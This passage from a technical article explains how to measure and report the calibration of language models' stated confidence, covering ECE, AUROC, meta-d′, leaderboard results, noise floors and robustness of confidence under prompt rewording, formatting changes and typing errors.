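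The way ties are counted matters because saturated confidence figures produce many of them. In the example's 21 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence in 11, the same confidence in 7 and the lower confidence in 3. Counting ties as half gives 0.69, but a homemade program that counts only strict wins would give 11/21, or 0.52, and one that counts ties as wins would give 0.86. Ties also prevent a service from accepting only the three most confident of these ten answers, because six share the top confidence. It could accept those six, of which 83% are right, or the eight at 90% confidence and above, of which 75% are right.

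### Changes in accuracy, and meta-d′

In the last row of the table of changes, ECE rises from 0.19 to 0.39 because accuracy fell while every stated confidence stayed the same. A tester who saw only the two ECE figures might conclude that the model had started stating higher confidence, when in fact the questions had become harder and its stated confidence hadn't dropped to match. The higher ECE correctly reflects a worse result for the user, but the cause and the likely remedy are different from those for a rise in confidence. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy next to ECE shows which one changed.

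Comparing sets of questions that differ in difficulty causes the same problem. In a study of calibration in African languages, Grimbly compared each language with a harder set of English questions, so that lower accuracy alone wouldn't account for the difference in ECE. The difficulty scores came from a public leaderboard or from the results of the other models in the study. This is a better comparison than using all the English questions, but it depends on how well the difficulty scores match the two sets.

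AUROC changes less with accuracy in the ten-answer example, but it still depends on accuracy. Psychologists had the same problem when measuring how well people judge their own perceptions. Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ to address it in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (2012).

In signal detection theory, the evidence a listener has for a faint tone varies randomly but is stronger on average when there is a tone. The distance between the averages with and without a tone, measured in standard deviations, is called d′. The listener reports a tone if the evidence is above a cutoff, and is more confident the further the evidence is from the cutoff. Under these assumptions, d′ and the cutoff determine how well confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones.

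Maniscalco and Lau work backward from the confidence ratings to find the d′ that would have produced them in a listener who used all the evidence. They call this value meta-d′. If meta-d′ equals the d′ measured from the answers, the listener's confidence ratings reflect all the information used in the answers. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.7 would mean that some of that information was missing from the ratings.

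When tones play on half the trials, one such ideal listener with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and another with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time. Their confidence ratings have AUROCs of about 0.66 and 0.80. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 for both, so the second listener's AUROC is higher because it hears better, not because it is a better judge of its own answers.

This adjustment is attractive for language models because stronger models also get more questions right. It suits true-or-false questions, where the model makes a two-way decision much like the listener's. The meaning of d′ is less clear for a question like "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", which has no fixed pair of alternatives. The single-threshold formula in Dai and Wang's scale experiment is also closer to an older measure that meta-d′ was designed to improve on. For most question sets, reporting AUROC alongside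 accuracy is easier to defend.

### Where current models stand

The best-known figures for stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very hard set of questions collected from experts in many subjects, with 2,500 in the final set. For Scale Labs' public leaderboard of the same name, testers ask each model for an answer and a confidence, and a smaller model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the key. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. For the ten-answer example, the RMS error is 0.22 and ECE is 0.19.

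The table gives some of Scale's results as of 1 May 2026, taken from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is the calibration error a model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
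| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 75.6 |

All five models were badly overconfident on these questions. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was almost as large as if it had stated 100% confidence on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro had nearly the same accuracy and a calibration error 13 points lower. Claude Opus 4.7's error was close to Gemini's, but it got fewer questions right, so it must have stated lower confidence on at least some questions.

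When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Both have since improved, and a good part of the fall in calibration error probably comes from the rise in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on a refined subset of 1,000 questions launched in September 2026, so its calibration error there would be only about 20 points even if it claimed certainty on every question. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a Risk Index that includes miscalibration on this exam as one of six safety tests, so a model could lower its risk score by learning more facts.

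The way the questions were chosen also exaggerates overconfidence, because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence, it gets 900 right. On a test made up of only the 100 it missed, its confidence would be 90% and its accuracy zero. This effect is strongest for the models used in the selection and should be weaker for later ones. Errors in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence by marking some right answers wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the keys for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the organizers have been revising the set since.

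The gaps are much smaller on easier questions. Dai and Wang's average ECE over MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA was 0.08 for GPT-5.2, 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Qwen3-30B. Even these figures may be too high. GPT-5.2 got 78% of GSM8K right in their tests, but GPT-4 got 93.6% in Xiong and colleagues' tests three years earlier. It seems more likely that Dai and Wang's program marked some correct answers wrong than that the newer model was worse at school arithmetic.

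*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model didn't have the best score, and newer models weren't always better than older ones, though larger models and more reasoning generally helped. Two models beat the human tester, which is encouraging, but there was only one tester. Several models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, presumably someone who guesses and states the true chance of being right. With four options, that person would have a Brier score of 0.1875. A model that got 60% right and always stated 95% would score 0.3625, about twice as bad, despite knowing far more. With 200 questions, that model's score would have a margin of error of about 0.06, so small differences between models don't mean much.

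The laboratories' reports contain less about calibration than one might expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". But its main factual test doesn't require the model to state its confidence. The test counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and subtracts the wrong from the right. Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 but also a 6% higher rate of wrong answers. Subtracting wrong answers means that answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so the test checks whether a model uses one sensible cutoff. It can't show whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The card's separate "overconfidence" test also measures behavior, namely whether the model reads a command-line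 tool's documentation before running a command.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A model could produce that result because it became more confident, or because its confidence stayed the same and it became willing to answer when less confident.

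## Scoring how much confidence changes between versions of a prompt

Suppose the tester rewords the prompt and asks the ten questions from the previous section again. The model gives the same ten answers, seven of them right, but now states 95% confidence in every one.

| Answers | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
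| 2 | 1 | 70% | 95% | +25 points |

### Measures of change

The mean shift is the average confidence after the edit minus the average before it, here 95 − 89 = 6 points. It shows whether a rewording makes the model sound more or less sure overall, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a rewording raised five confidences by 20 points and lowered the other five by 20, the mean shift would be zero.

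Obadinma and Zhu compared Llama-3-8B's confidence on a set of movie reviews with its confidence on versions from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts edited to make models misclassify them. When the model rated each step of its reasoning, its average confidence rose only from 80.2% to 81.3%, but its confidence changed on 83.2% of the individual reviews.

Mean absolute change avoids the cancellation by ignoring the direction of each change:

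Mean absolute change = (1/N) Σ |confidence after − confidence before|

In the ten-answer example it is also 6 points, or 0.06, because no confidence fell.

With more than two versions of a prompt, the tester has to decide which ones to compare. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) averages the absolute difference over every pair of versions. It does this for correctness, but the same formula works for confidence. If five wordings of one question give 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% and 70%, four of the ten pairs differ by 25 points, so the average is 10 points. Averaging only the differences from the original wording gives 6.25 points if the original gave 95%, and 25 if it gave 70%. Using all pairs avoids this dependence on the original. Comparing with the original makes more sense for an engineer who already uses one prompt and wants to know the effect of changing it.

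Across ten answers, a mean absolute change of 6 points could come from all ten changing by 6 points or from one changing by 60. Reporting the share of answers affected and the average change among them distinguishes these cases. In the example, the rewording affected 40% of the answers and raised their confidence by an average of 15 points.

A paper may not count affected items the same way throughout. Obadinma and Zhu define them as items whose confidence an attack lowered, and report the average drop among them. But in a control experiment that added random words to Llama-3-8B's system prompt, they reported that 57.7% of items were affected, with an average drop of −0.1 points. A negative drop is a rise, so this count must include items whose confidence went up, and the rises and drops nearly canceled out. It's clearer to report rises and drops separately.

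The answer-flip rate is the share of items on which the model changed its answer. It should be reported separately for items the model first got right and items it first got wrong, because changing a right answer always lowers accuracy, while changing a wrong one either raises accuracy or leaves it the same. If a model gets 70 of 100 true-or-false questions right and then flips ten answers, its accuracy could end up anywhere from 60% to 80%. Each rate should also be reported with the number of answers it is based on, since a single flip among only three wrong answers gives a rate of 33%.

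*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares many versions of a prompt using a consistency ratio, which is the count of the most common answer divided by the number of valid versions. A model that answers 1869 under eight of ten wordings scores 0.8 whether or not 1869 is correct, so the ratio has to be reported alongside accuracy.

The tester also recomputes the scores from the previous section on each version of the prompt, because these measures don't show whether the confidence is still useful.

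| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overconfidence | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.2315 | 0.2725 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An average change of 6 points removed all discrimination because it raised exactly the confidences that had been lower than the rest. Lowering every original confidence by 19 points, as in the previous section, would give a mean absolute change three times as large, but it would improve ECE and leave AUROC unchanged.

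### Intervals for a change

A bootstrap interval for a change should resample questions, drawing both readings for each question together. In the example, signed overconfidence rose by 0.06. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives an interval from about −0.33 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether overconfidence rose or fell. Pairing them gives an interval from just above zero to 0.13. The paired interval is narrower because the answers are the same in both runs, so luck in which questions the model got right cancels out.

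In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used paired intervals to compare stated confidence with token-probability confidence in five small open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. Changing that text reversed which kind of confidence had the higher AUROC in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang count only eight of these reversals as established, because they require the paired interval to exclude zero both before and after the change. A claim that rewording a prompt changed which model is better calibrated should meet the same standard.

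If 100 questions are each run in ten wordings, the 1,000 results aren't independent, because a question that is hard in one wording is likely to be hard in the others. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* handles this with generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for related observations. A simpler method is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, each with all its wordings.

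### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia and colleagues propose three scores that don't require anyone to mark the answers right or wrong. Their robustness score measures how much the confidence in an answer varies across equivalent prompts:

Robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ SD(confidences across prompts that gave the same answer)

SD is the standard deviation, and the sum runs over the N questions. The tester picks one prompt as the default. For each question, the tester keeps only the prompts whose answer means the same as the default prompt's answer.

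With two prompts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two confidences. In the ten-answer example, that is 2.5 points for two answers, 12.5 for two others and zero for the rest. The average is 3 points, so the robustness score is 0.97. This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of readings. The sample version divides by one less than that number and gives 0.96. The Python libraries NumPy and pandas have different defaults, so researchers should report which version they used.

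A score of 0.97 is misleadingly high for a rewording that made confidence worthless. This is partly because the lowest possible score is 0.5, since confidences between 0 and 1 can't have a population standard deviation above 0.5. Xia and colleagues give an example in which a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to a question about titanium under ten prompts, with 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. Its robustness score for that question was 0.50.

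They also give a stricter definition of robustness. A method of estimating confidence is robust if its confidences for any two equivalent prompts differ by no more than a tolerance ε. They prove that such a method must score at least 1 − ε/2, which is 0.95 for a tolerance of 10 points. But a high score doesn't show that every change was small. The ten-answer example scores 0.97 even though two of its confidences moved by 25 points.

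The other two scores keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. The tester samples several answers to each question, with some randomness, and groups them by meaning. Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group, so it is high if "1869" and "It opened in 1869" get similar confidence. Sensitivity measures whether answers with different meanings get different confidence:

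Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

D is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. The second term is D between the largest group and itself, including each answer paired with itself. Subtracting it removes the variation unrelated to meaning.

Suppose a model answers 1869 three times, with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and 1871 once, with 60%. The standard deviation within the 1869 group is 4.7 points, so stability is 0.95. The differences between the two groups are 30, 30 and 20 points, which average 26.7. Comparing each confidence in the 1869 group with all three in that group, including itself, gives four differences of 10 points and five of zero, which average 4.4. Sensitivity is 0.267 − 0.044, or about 0.22.

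The simulation from the first section, which includes an estimator that ignores the answer, shows what these scores add to the usual ones. Each question has a difficulty *d*, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each of its ten answers is correct with probability 1 − *d*. Correct answers to a question all count as having one meaning, and wrong answers all count as having another. The table gives the results for four hypothetical ways of estimating confidence.

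| Confidence in each answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − *d*, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% with probability 1 − *d*, otherwise 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The estimator in the second row gets a high AUROC by ranking answers on question difficulty alone, which works across questions because most right answers belong to easy questions and most wrong answers to hard ones. Among the ten answers to any single question, its AUROC would be 0.5, so it wouldn't help a user decide between 1869 and 1871. Stated confidence in the real models that Xia and colleagues tested came close to this pattern.

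The third row shows a weakness in the sensitivity score. That estimator sets its confidence without using the answer, yet it scores 0.18. Much of that score comes from the absolute value in the formula. When confidence happens to vary more among equivalent answers than between different ones, the difference is negative, and the absolute value makes it count as sensitivity. A tester should therefore read sensitivity alongside stability, or drop the absolute value so that chance differences cancel out.

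### Checking that an edit preserves the meaning

All these comparisons assume that the versions of the prompt ask for the same thing. Xia and colleagues make this more likely by keeping the question fixed and varying only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They note that stronger edits are hard to make without changing the meaning. A tester who edits the question needs some way to check that its meaning hasn't changed.

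Embedding similarity takes the least computation. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Obadinma and Zhu reject an edit if the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors falls below 80%. But a small edit can reverse a question without changing its subject. "In what year did the Suez Canal close?" would probably pass as a version of the question about when it opened. One of their attacks deletes words at random. Deleting "least" from "Which drug is least likely to cause drowsiness?" nearly reverses its meaning, and in a long clinical question one missing word would hardly affect the vector. The check can also reject good paraphrases that share few words with the original, such as "When did the waterway from Port Said to Suez come into service?"

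An entailment classifier is a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) use one to compare answers, counting two as equivalent if each follows from the other. Xia and colleagues mention this method as an alternative to their own. It should catch more reversals, but a question isn't true or false, so the tester first has to turn it into a statement, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1869". The two-way rule can also be too strict. "It opened on 17 November 1869" implies "It opened in 1869", but not the other way round, so the rule would treat two correct answers as different.

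Xia and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to judge which answers meant the same thing. When two people and GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of its groupings, the people approved 97.5% and 96.5%, and GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%. These rates are probably a little high, since it's easier to approve a sensible-looking grouping than to notice its errors. Judge models also have biases, and GPT-4o was one of the models being tested. A judge could overlook the same ambiguity in a reworded question that misled the model being tested.

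Human review is the best check for a small test, but it is slow, and people disagree. The two reviewers disagreed about the correctness of 7% of the answers. People who know the original question may also read its meaning into a garbled version, and a reviewer without medical training might not notice that a synonym has changed the diagnosis.

Reviewers should check the edits before running the model. If they inspect only the edits that caused large changes and discard the faulty ones, faulty edits that caused no change will stay in the test and make the model look more robust than it is. For a large test, a reasonable compromise is to filter the edits automatically, have people check a random sample, and report how many of those they rejected.

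### The noise floor

A model can give different confidences for the same prompt because the tester allows some randomness in its replies or because the provider's servers process requests slightly differently each time. Before rewording anything, the tester should run the original prompt at least twice and compute the same measures between those runs. The result is the noise floor, the amount of change that occurs without any edit.

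Stated confidence can vary considerably even when the prompt stays the same. If repeated readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, two readings of the same prompt differ by 5.6 points on average. A mean absolute change of 6 points after a rewording would therefore be only 0.4 points more than the change expected from repeating the original prompt.

Subtracting the floor doesn't fix the problem. If a rewording really lowers every confidence by 5 points, the mean absolute change with this much noise is 7.0 points, and subtracting 5.6 leaves only 1.4. Running each version several times and comparing the averages works better. With ten runs of each, the floor falls to 1.8 points and the measured change is 5.0, which matches the true change.

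Noise may explain much of a result from the first section. Matta and colleagues found that agreement among 16 repeated answers changed by 0.163 between paraphrases, far more than stated confidence did. They attribute this to drawing separate samples for each prompt. If a model gives its most common answer half the time, agreement will differ by about 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 answers to the same prompt. Rewording may therefore change agreement by much less than 0.163. Running the same prompt twice would have shown how much of the change was noise.

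Turning off random sampling removes most of the noise. Xia and colleagues did this when they measured robustness, and Obadinma and Zhu did it for three of their four elicitation procedures. Their fourth procedure averages the confidence from three randomly sampled replies. With Llama-3-8B, that average changed for 97.7% of the movie reviews, but many of the averages would probably have changed even without an edit to the prompt.

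### Picking the lowest reading

Noise distorts the results more when the tester tries many edits and keeps the one with the lowest confidence. If the readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 25 will be about 10 points below the mean on average, even if no edit has any effect. Noise also inflates the share of items that seem affected. Without any real effect, the original reading is as likely as each of the 25 others to be the lowest, so at least one edit will seem to lower confidence on 25 items out of 26, or 96%. Rounding to multiples of five produces ties, which reduce this share, but it can still be large.

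In outline, Obadinma and Zhu's typing-error attack makes up to 25 rounds of random errors and accepts a new version only if the model's confidence is lower than on the original. With the randomness set to zero, a low reading should recur, so it is a real property of that particular prompt. But it is still one of the worst results from up to 25 attempts, so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical typing error. If confidence is instead averaged over three random replies, some of the drop may be luck and would disappear on a second run.

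To keep the choice of edit from biasing the measurement, the tester runs the chosen prompt and the original several more times after the search and reports only the new confidence readings. The tester can also run the original prompt 25 times and keep the lowest reading, which shows how large a drop the same search would find from noise alone.

### Reporting answer flips separately

When a model changes its answer, its confidence should often change too. The table shows an invented example in which rewording 100 questions changes the model's answers to 30 of them.

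| First answer | Second answer | Questions | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong | Same | 10 | 70% | 70% |

The mean shift is zero and the mean absolute change is 6 points, the same as in the ten-answer example. But here the confidence changed as a user would want, falling when the model switched to a wrong answer and rising when it switched to a right one. AUROC is 1 both before and after. The failure is in the 30 changed answers, which a single average of the confidence changes does not show.

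Published measures differ in how they handle rewordings that change the model's answer. Matta and colleagues compare the highest confidence the model gives to any answer under each paraphrase. If it gives 1869 at 90% under one wording and 1871 at 90% under another, their measure records no change. Xia and colleagues leave out prompts that change the answer. This kept 88% of prompts on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 64% on PopQA, where the models were least accurate. Their robustness score is therefore least informative about the questions that were hardest for the models. If every rewording of a question changes the answer, their formula scores the question as perfectly robust, because only the default prompt's confidence remains and the standard deviation of a single number is zero.

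Obadinma and Zhu found the largest changes in confidence on questions where the answer changed, so leaving those questions out can also remove the largest changes. Their attacks stop searching as soon as the answer changes, so the final confidence on those questions is for a different answer and comes from a shorter search than on the other questions.

A tester can avoid most of this confusion by reporting the change in confidence only for questions whose answer stayed the same, and by separately counting how many right and wrong first answers flipped. ECE and AUROC should still cover all the questions, because users receive the flipped answers too.

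Testers can sometimes prevent flips by writing the original answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the confidence. When Kim and Kang did this with each model's own answer, confidence changed by at most 0.022 for any model and question set, so the procedure adds little error. However, some commercial services don't let the tester write the start of a reply. Also, if the reworded prompt would have led the model to a different answer, this method measures confidence in an answer that no user would have seen.

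## Testing with rewording, formatting and surrounding text

Users and engineers often change prompts without meaning to cause a failure. To test how these changes affect stated confidence, a tester runs a fixed set of questions twice with a default prompt to measure the noise floor, then changes one part of the prompt at a time. Each kind of change has side effects that can look like a change in confidence.

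| Change | Example | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | "The Suez Canal opened in which year?" | The meaning may shift |
| Rewording the answer instruction | "Answer the question" becomes "Provide an answer" | The grading program may misread answers in a new format |
| Rewording the elicitation prompt | "Confidence" becomes "certainty", or 0–100 becomes 0–10 | Converting between scales can move the number |
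| Reordering | The answer options swap places | The right answer may have a new letter |
| Typing errors | "Suez Cnaal" | An error in a number or name can change the question |
| Irrelevant text | Two pages of a play before the question | A long prompt leaves less room for the reply |
| Another language | "¿En qué año se inauguró el canal de Suez?" | The model may know less in that language |

Instructions are the easiest part of the prompt to edit, because one rewording works for every question and a person can check ten rewordings in a few minutes. Each paraphrase of a question needs its own check. Testing edits to the elicitation prompt also takes little compute if the model states its confidence in a second call, since the tester can reuse the stored answers.

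Testing every combination quickly multiplies the number of prompts. With ten wordings of the question, ten answer instructions and seven elicitation prompts, changing one part at a time takes 25 prompts per question, including the default, while testing all the combinations takes 700. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question, four instruction wordings and five settings for how the model picks its words, which would produce 600 replies per question if fully combined. But changing one part at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two particular wordings appear together. A sensible compromise is to vary the parts separately on the full set, then try combinations of a few wordings on perhaps 50 questions.

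### Rewording the answer instruction

Xia and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of ordinary rewording. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of four sets. They used ten instructions that all asked for a short answer, five beginning with "Answer" and five with "Provide". A second prompt, which never changed, then asked for the model's confidence. The table gives the average results for stated confidence.

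| Question set | Robustness | Sensitivity | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Robustness is almost perfect on all four sets, but calibration is very poor on two of them. The 11 models' accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower on PopQA than on SciQ, and ECE was 46 points higher, so their stated confidence can't have fallen much on the harder questions. This is the steady but uninformative confidence described in the first section.

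The low sensitivity scores mean that confidence hardly changed when a model gave a different answer to the same question. Xia and colleagues also checked whether it changed more when only one of the two answers was right. For stated confidence, average sensitivity was 0.089 in those cases and 0.084 when both answers were right or both wrong. The probability of the token "True" was more sensitive, at 0.347 and 0.231 respectively.

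GPT-4o had a lower robustness score than the average model (0.962 compared with 0.986), but its AUROC of 0.70 was higher than the averages in the table. Across all the models and methods, more robust confidence scores tended to have lower AUROC, with a rank correlation of −0.33. We would expect this if some of the robustness comes from saturation, so choosing a model by its robustness score alone could easily lead to a worse choice.

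The design also makes high scores likely. The questions and the elicitation prompt never changed, so when two instructions produced the same answer, the model saw almost the same text each time it stated its confidence. Xia and colleagues explain the steadiness this way. The robustness score also leaves out instructions that changed the answer. The 0.99 therefore applies to short factual questions in English, with the same answer and a nearly identical prompt. The experiment can't show what happens when two users word a question differently.

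### Rewording the request for confidence

In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues kept the answer instruction fixed and used seven different elicitation prompts. Three asked for a "probability" on different scales, two replaced that word with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", once as a plain list and once as lettered options. Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, which means the typical standard deviation rose from 1.4 points to 8.7. Switching to phrases had more effect than changing the word or the scale. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble, especially with the lettered phrases.

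Part of the drop comes from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "Almost Certain" as 95%, so a model that stated 100% under the five numerical prompts and chose "Almost Certain" under the other two would score only 0.977, despite expressing the highest confidence it could each time. Reporting a separate score for the numerical prompts would avoid this problem. The "certainty" prompt, as printed, also asks for a number between 0 and 10, although the paper groups it with prompts for a number between 0 and 1. If the experiment used the printed wording, the mismatch could have added spurious variation.

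Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found little agreement between three ways of measuring a model's confidence. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to either answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. Before running the test, they decided that two formats would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 to count as measuring the same thing. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

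A model that is at least 90% sure should always answer rather than pass, because answering with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions. Either their stated confidence was too high or they applied the scoring rule badly, and with models this small it could well be both.

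These near-zero correlations can coexist with high robustness scores because the stated confidences are so close together. Suppose one wording gives 95% on half the questions and 100% on the rest, and another wording swaps the two figures. The robustness score is then 0.975, even though the correlation is −1.

The small wording check in *Look It Up*, mentioned in the first section, found much higher correlations. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to "rate" their confidence or to "accompany" the answer with a confidence score. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it. Because there were only 100 questions, a correlation of 0.84 has an uncertainty range of about 0.77 to 0.89.

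The check suggests that these two models rank questions in a similar order under both wordings, unlike the small Qwen models under their different formats. It doesn't show that the wordings are equally calibrated. For example, under one wording a model might state 90% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 70% on questions it gets right 70% of the time. If it stated 70% and 50% on the same questions under the other wording, the correlation would be 1, but ECE would be 0 for the first wording and 0.20 for the second. Comparing calibration would have required the mean confidence, accuracy and ECE for each wording. Both wordings also asked for the answer in the same reply, so some of the differences could come from the models changing their answers.

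### Format changes that break the measurement

Changing a prompt's format can stop the tester's software from reading the replies. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, dated December 2026, has the clearest examples. Its main confidence results come from testing five small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on 500 questions from each of five question sets. The researchers used five versions of the prompt: a plain instruction, the instruction placed before the question, three worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and no explicit instruction. They then asked for a probability between 0 and 1 in a follow-up prompt, worded the same way each time.

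With the plain instruction, Mistral-7B almost stopped giving readable confidence figures on three of the five sets. The table shows its parse rates.

| Question set | Plain instruction | Instruction first | Three examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
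| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

These 20 figures average 66%, which looks mediocre but usable, even though some prompts produced almost nothing. One possible cause is the plain instruction, which, at least for the exam questions, told the model to answer with only a letter. Mistral may have kept following it when asked for its confidence. The confidence reply was also limited to eight tokens, so a short preamble could have left no room for the number.

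The failure depended on the elicitation prompt as well. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the parse rate with the plain instruction rose from 0.2% to 32.4% on SST-2 and from 20.6% to 77.6% on ARC-Challenge. Testing a few combinations would find this kind of interaction. A tester who noticed the 0.2% parse rate could raise it by rewording one line, whereas dropping the unreadable replies would leave only one answer out of 500 for calculating calibration.

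Where enough replies were readable, the models were overconfident on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. They got between 16% and 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Switching to percentages changed this gap by less than ten points for four of the five models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap fell from 60 points to 32, but only one version of the prompt had enough readable replies to count. On the easier sets, the results were mixed, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

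The models had at most 32 tokens to answer in these versions of the prompt, too few to work through a hard problem, so the low accuracy partly reflects the format. The format doesn't justify the stated confidence, which averaged roughly 83% to 98%, because a model that has to guess should report low confidence.

Grading can fail in the same way. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, measured average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. The grading program accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter, but the models were ending with sentences. After the researchers made each model finish its reasoning with a single letter, accuracy was 80.8%. If a model had stated 90% confidence throughout, the faulty grader would have made its overconfidence appear to rise from about 10 percentage points to 76. Whenever accuracy falls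 sharply after a format change, the tester should read some of the replies before drawing conclusions about confidence.

Some format effects are real, though. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered all five models' accuracy on SST-2 and AG News by 6 to 47 points, but had little effect on the two sets of exam questions. If confidence doesn't fall with accuracy, a harmless-looking change to a template can make calibration much worse.

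### Typing errors

Random errors are easy to generate, but many are unlike the mistakes people make. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compares random character swaps with real misspellings in GSM8K arithmetic problems. The researchers tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, and used a confidence score computed inside the model. Randomly swapping neighboring characters lowered the score's AUROC from 0.666 to 0.575, and accuracy was only 37%. When the researchers instead used real misspellings from a list on Wikipedia and left the numbers unchanged, accuracy was 76.5% and AUROC fell only to 0.633.

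Much of the difference probably comes from damaged numbers. If a swap turns 12 apples into 21, the model is solving a different problem, and marking it against the original answer makes it look both wrong and overconfident. A fair test of typing errors should use common misspellings, leave numbers and names intact, and report the share of words that contain an error. It should also use several error rates to show whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

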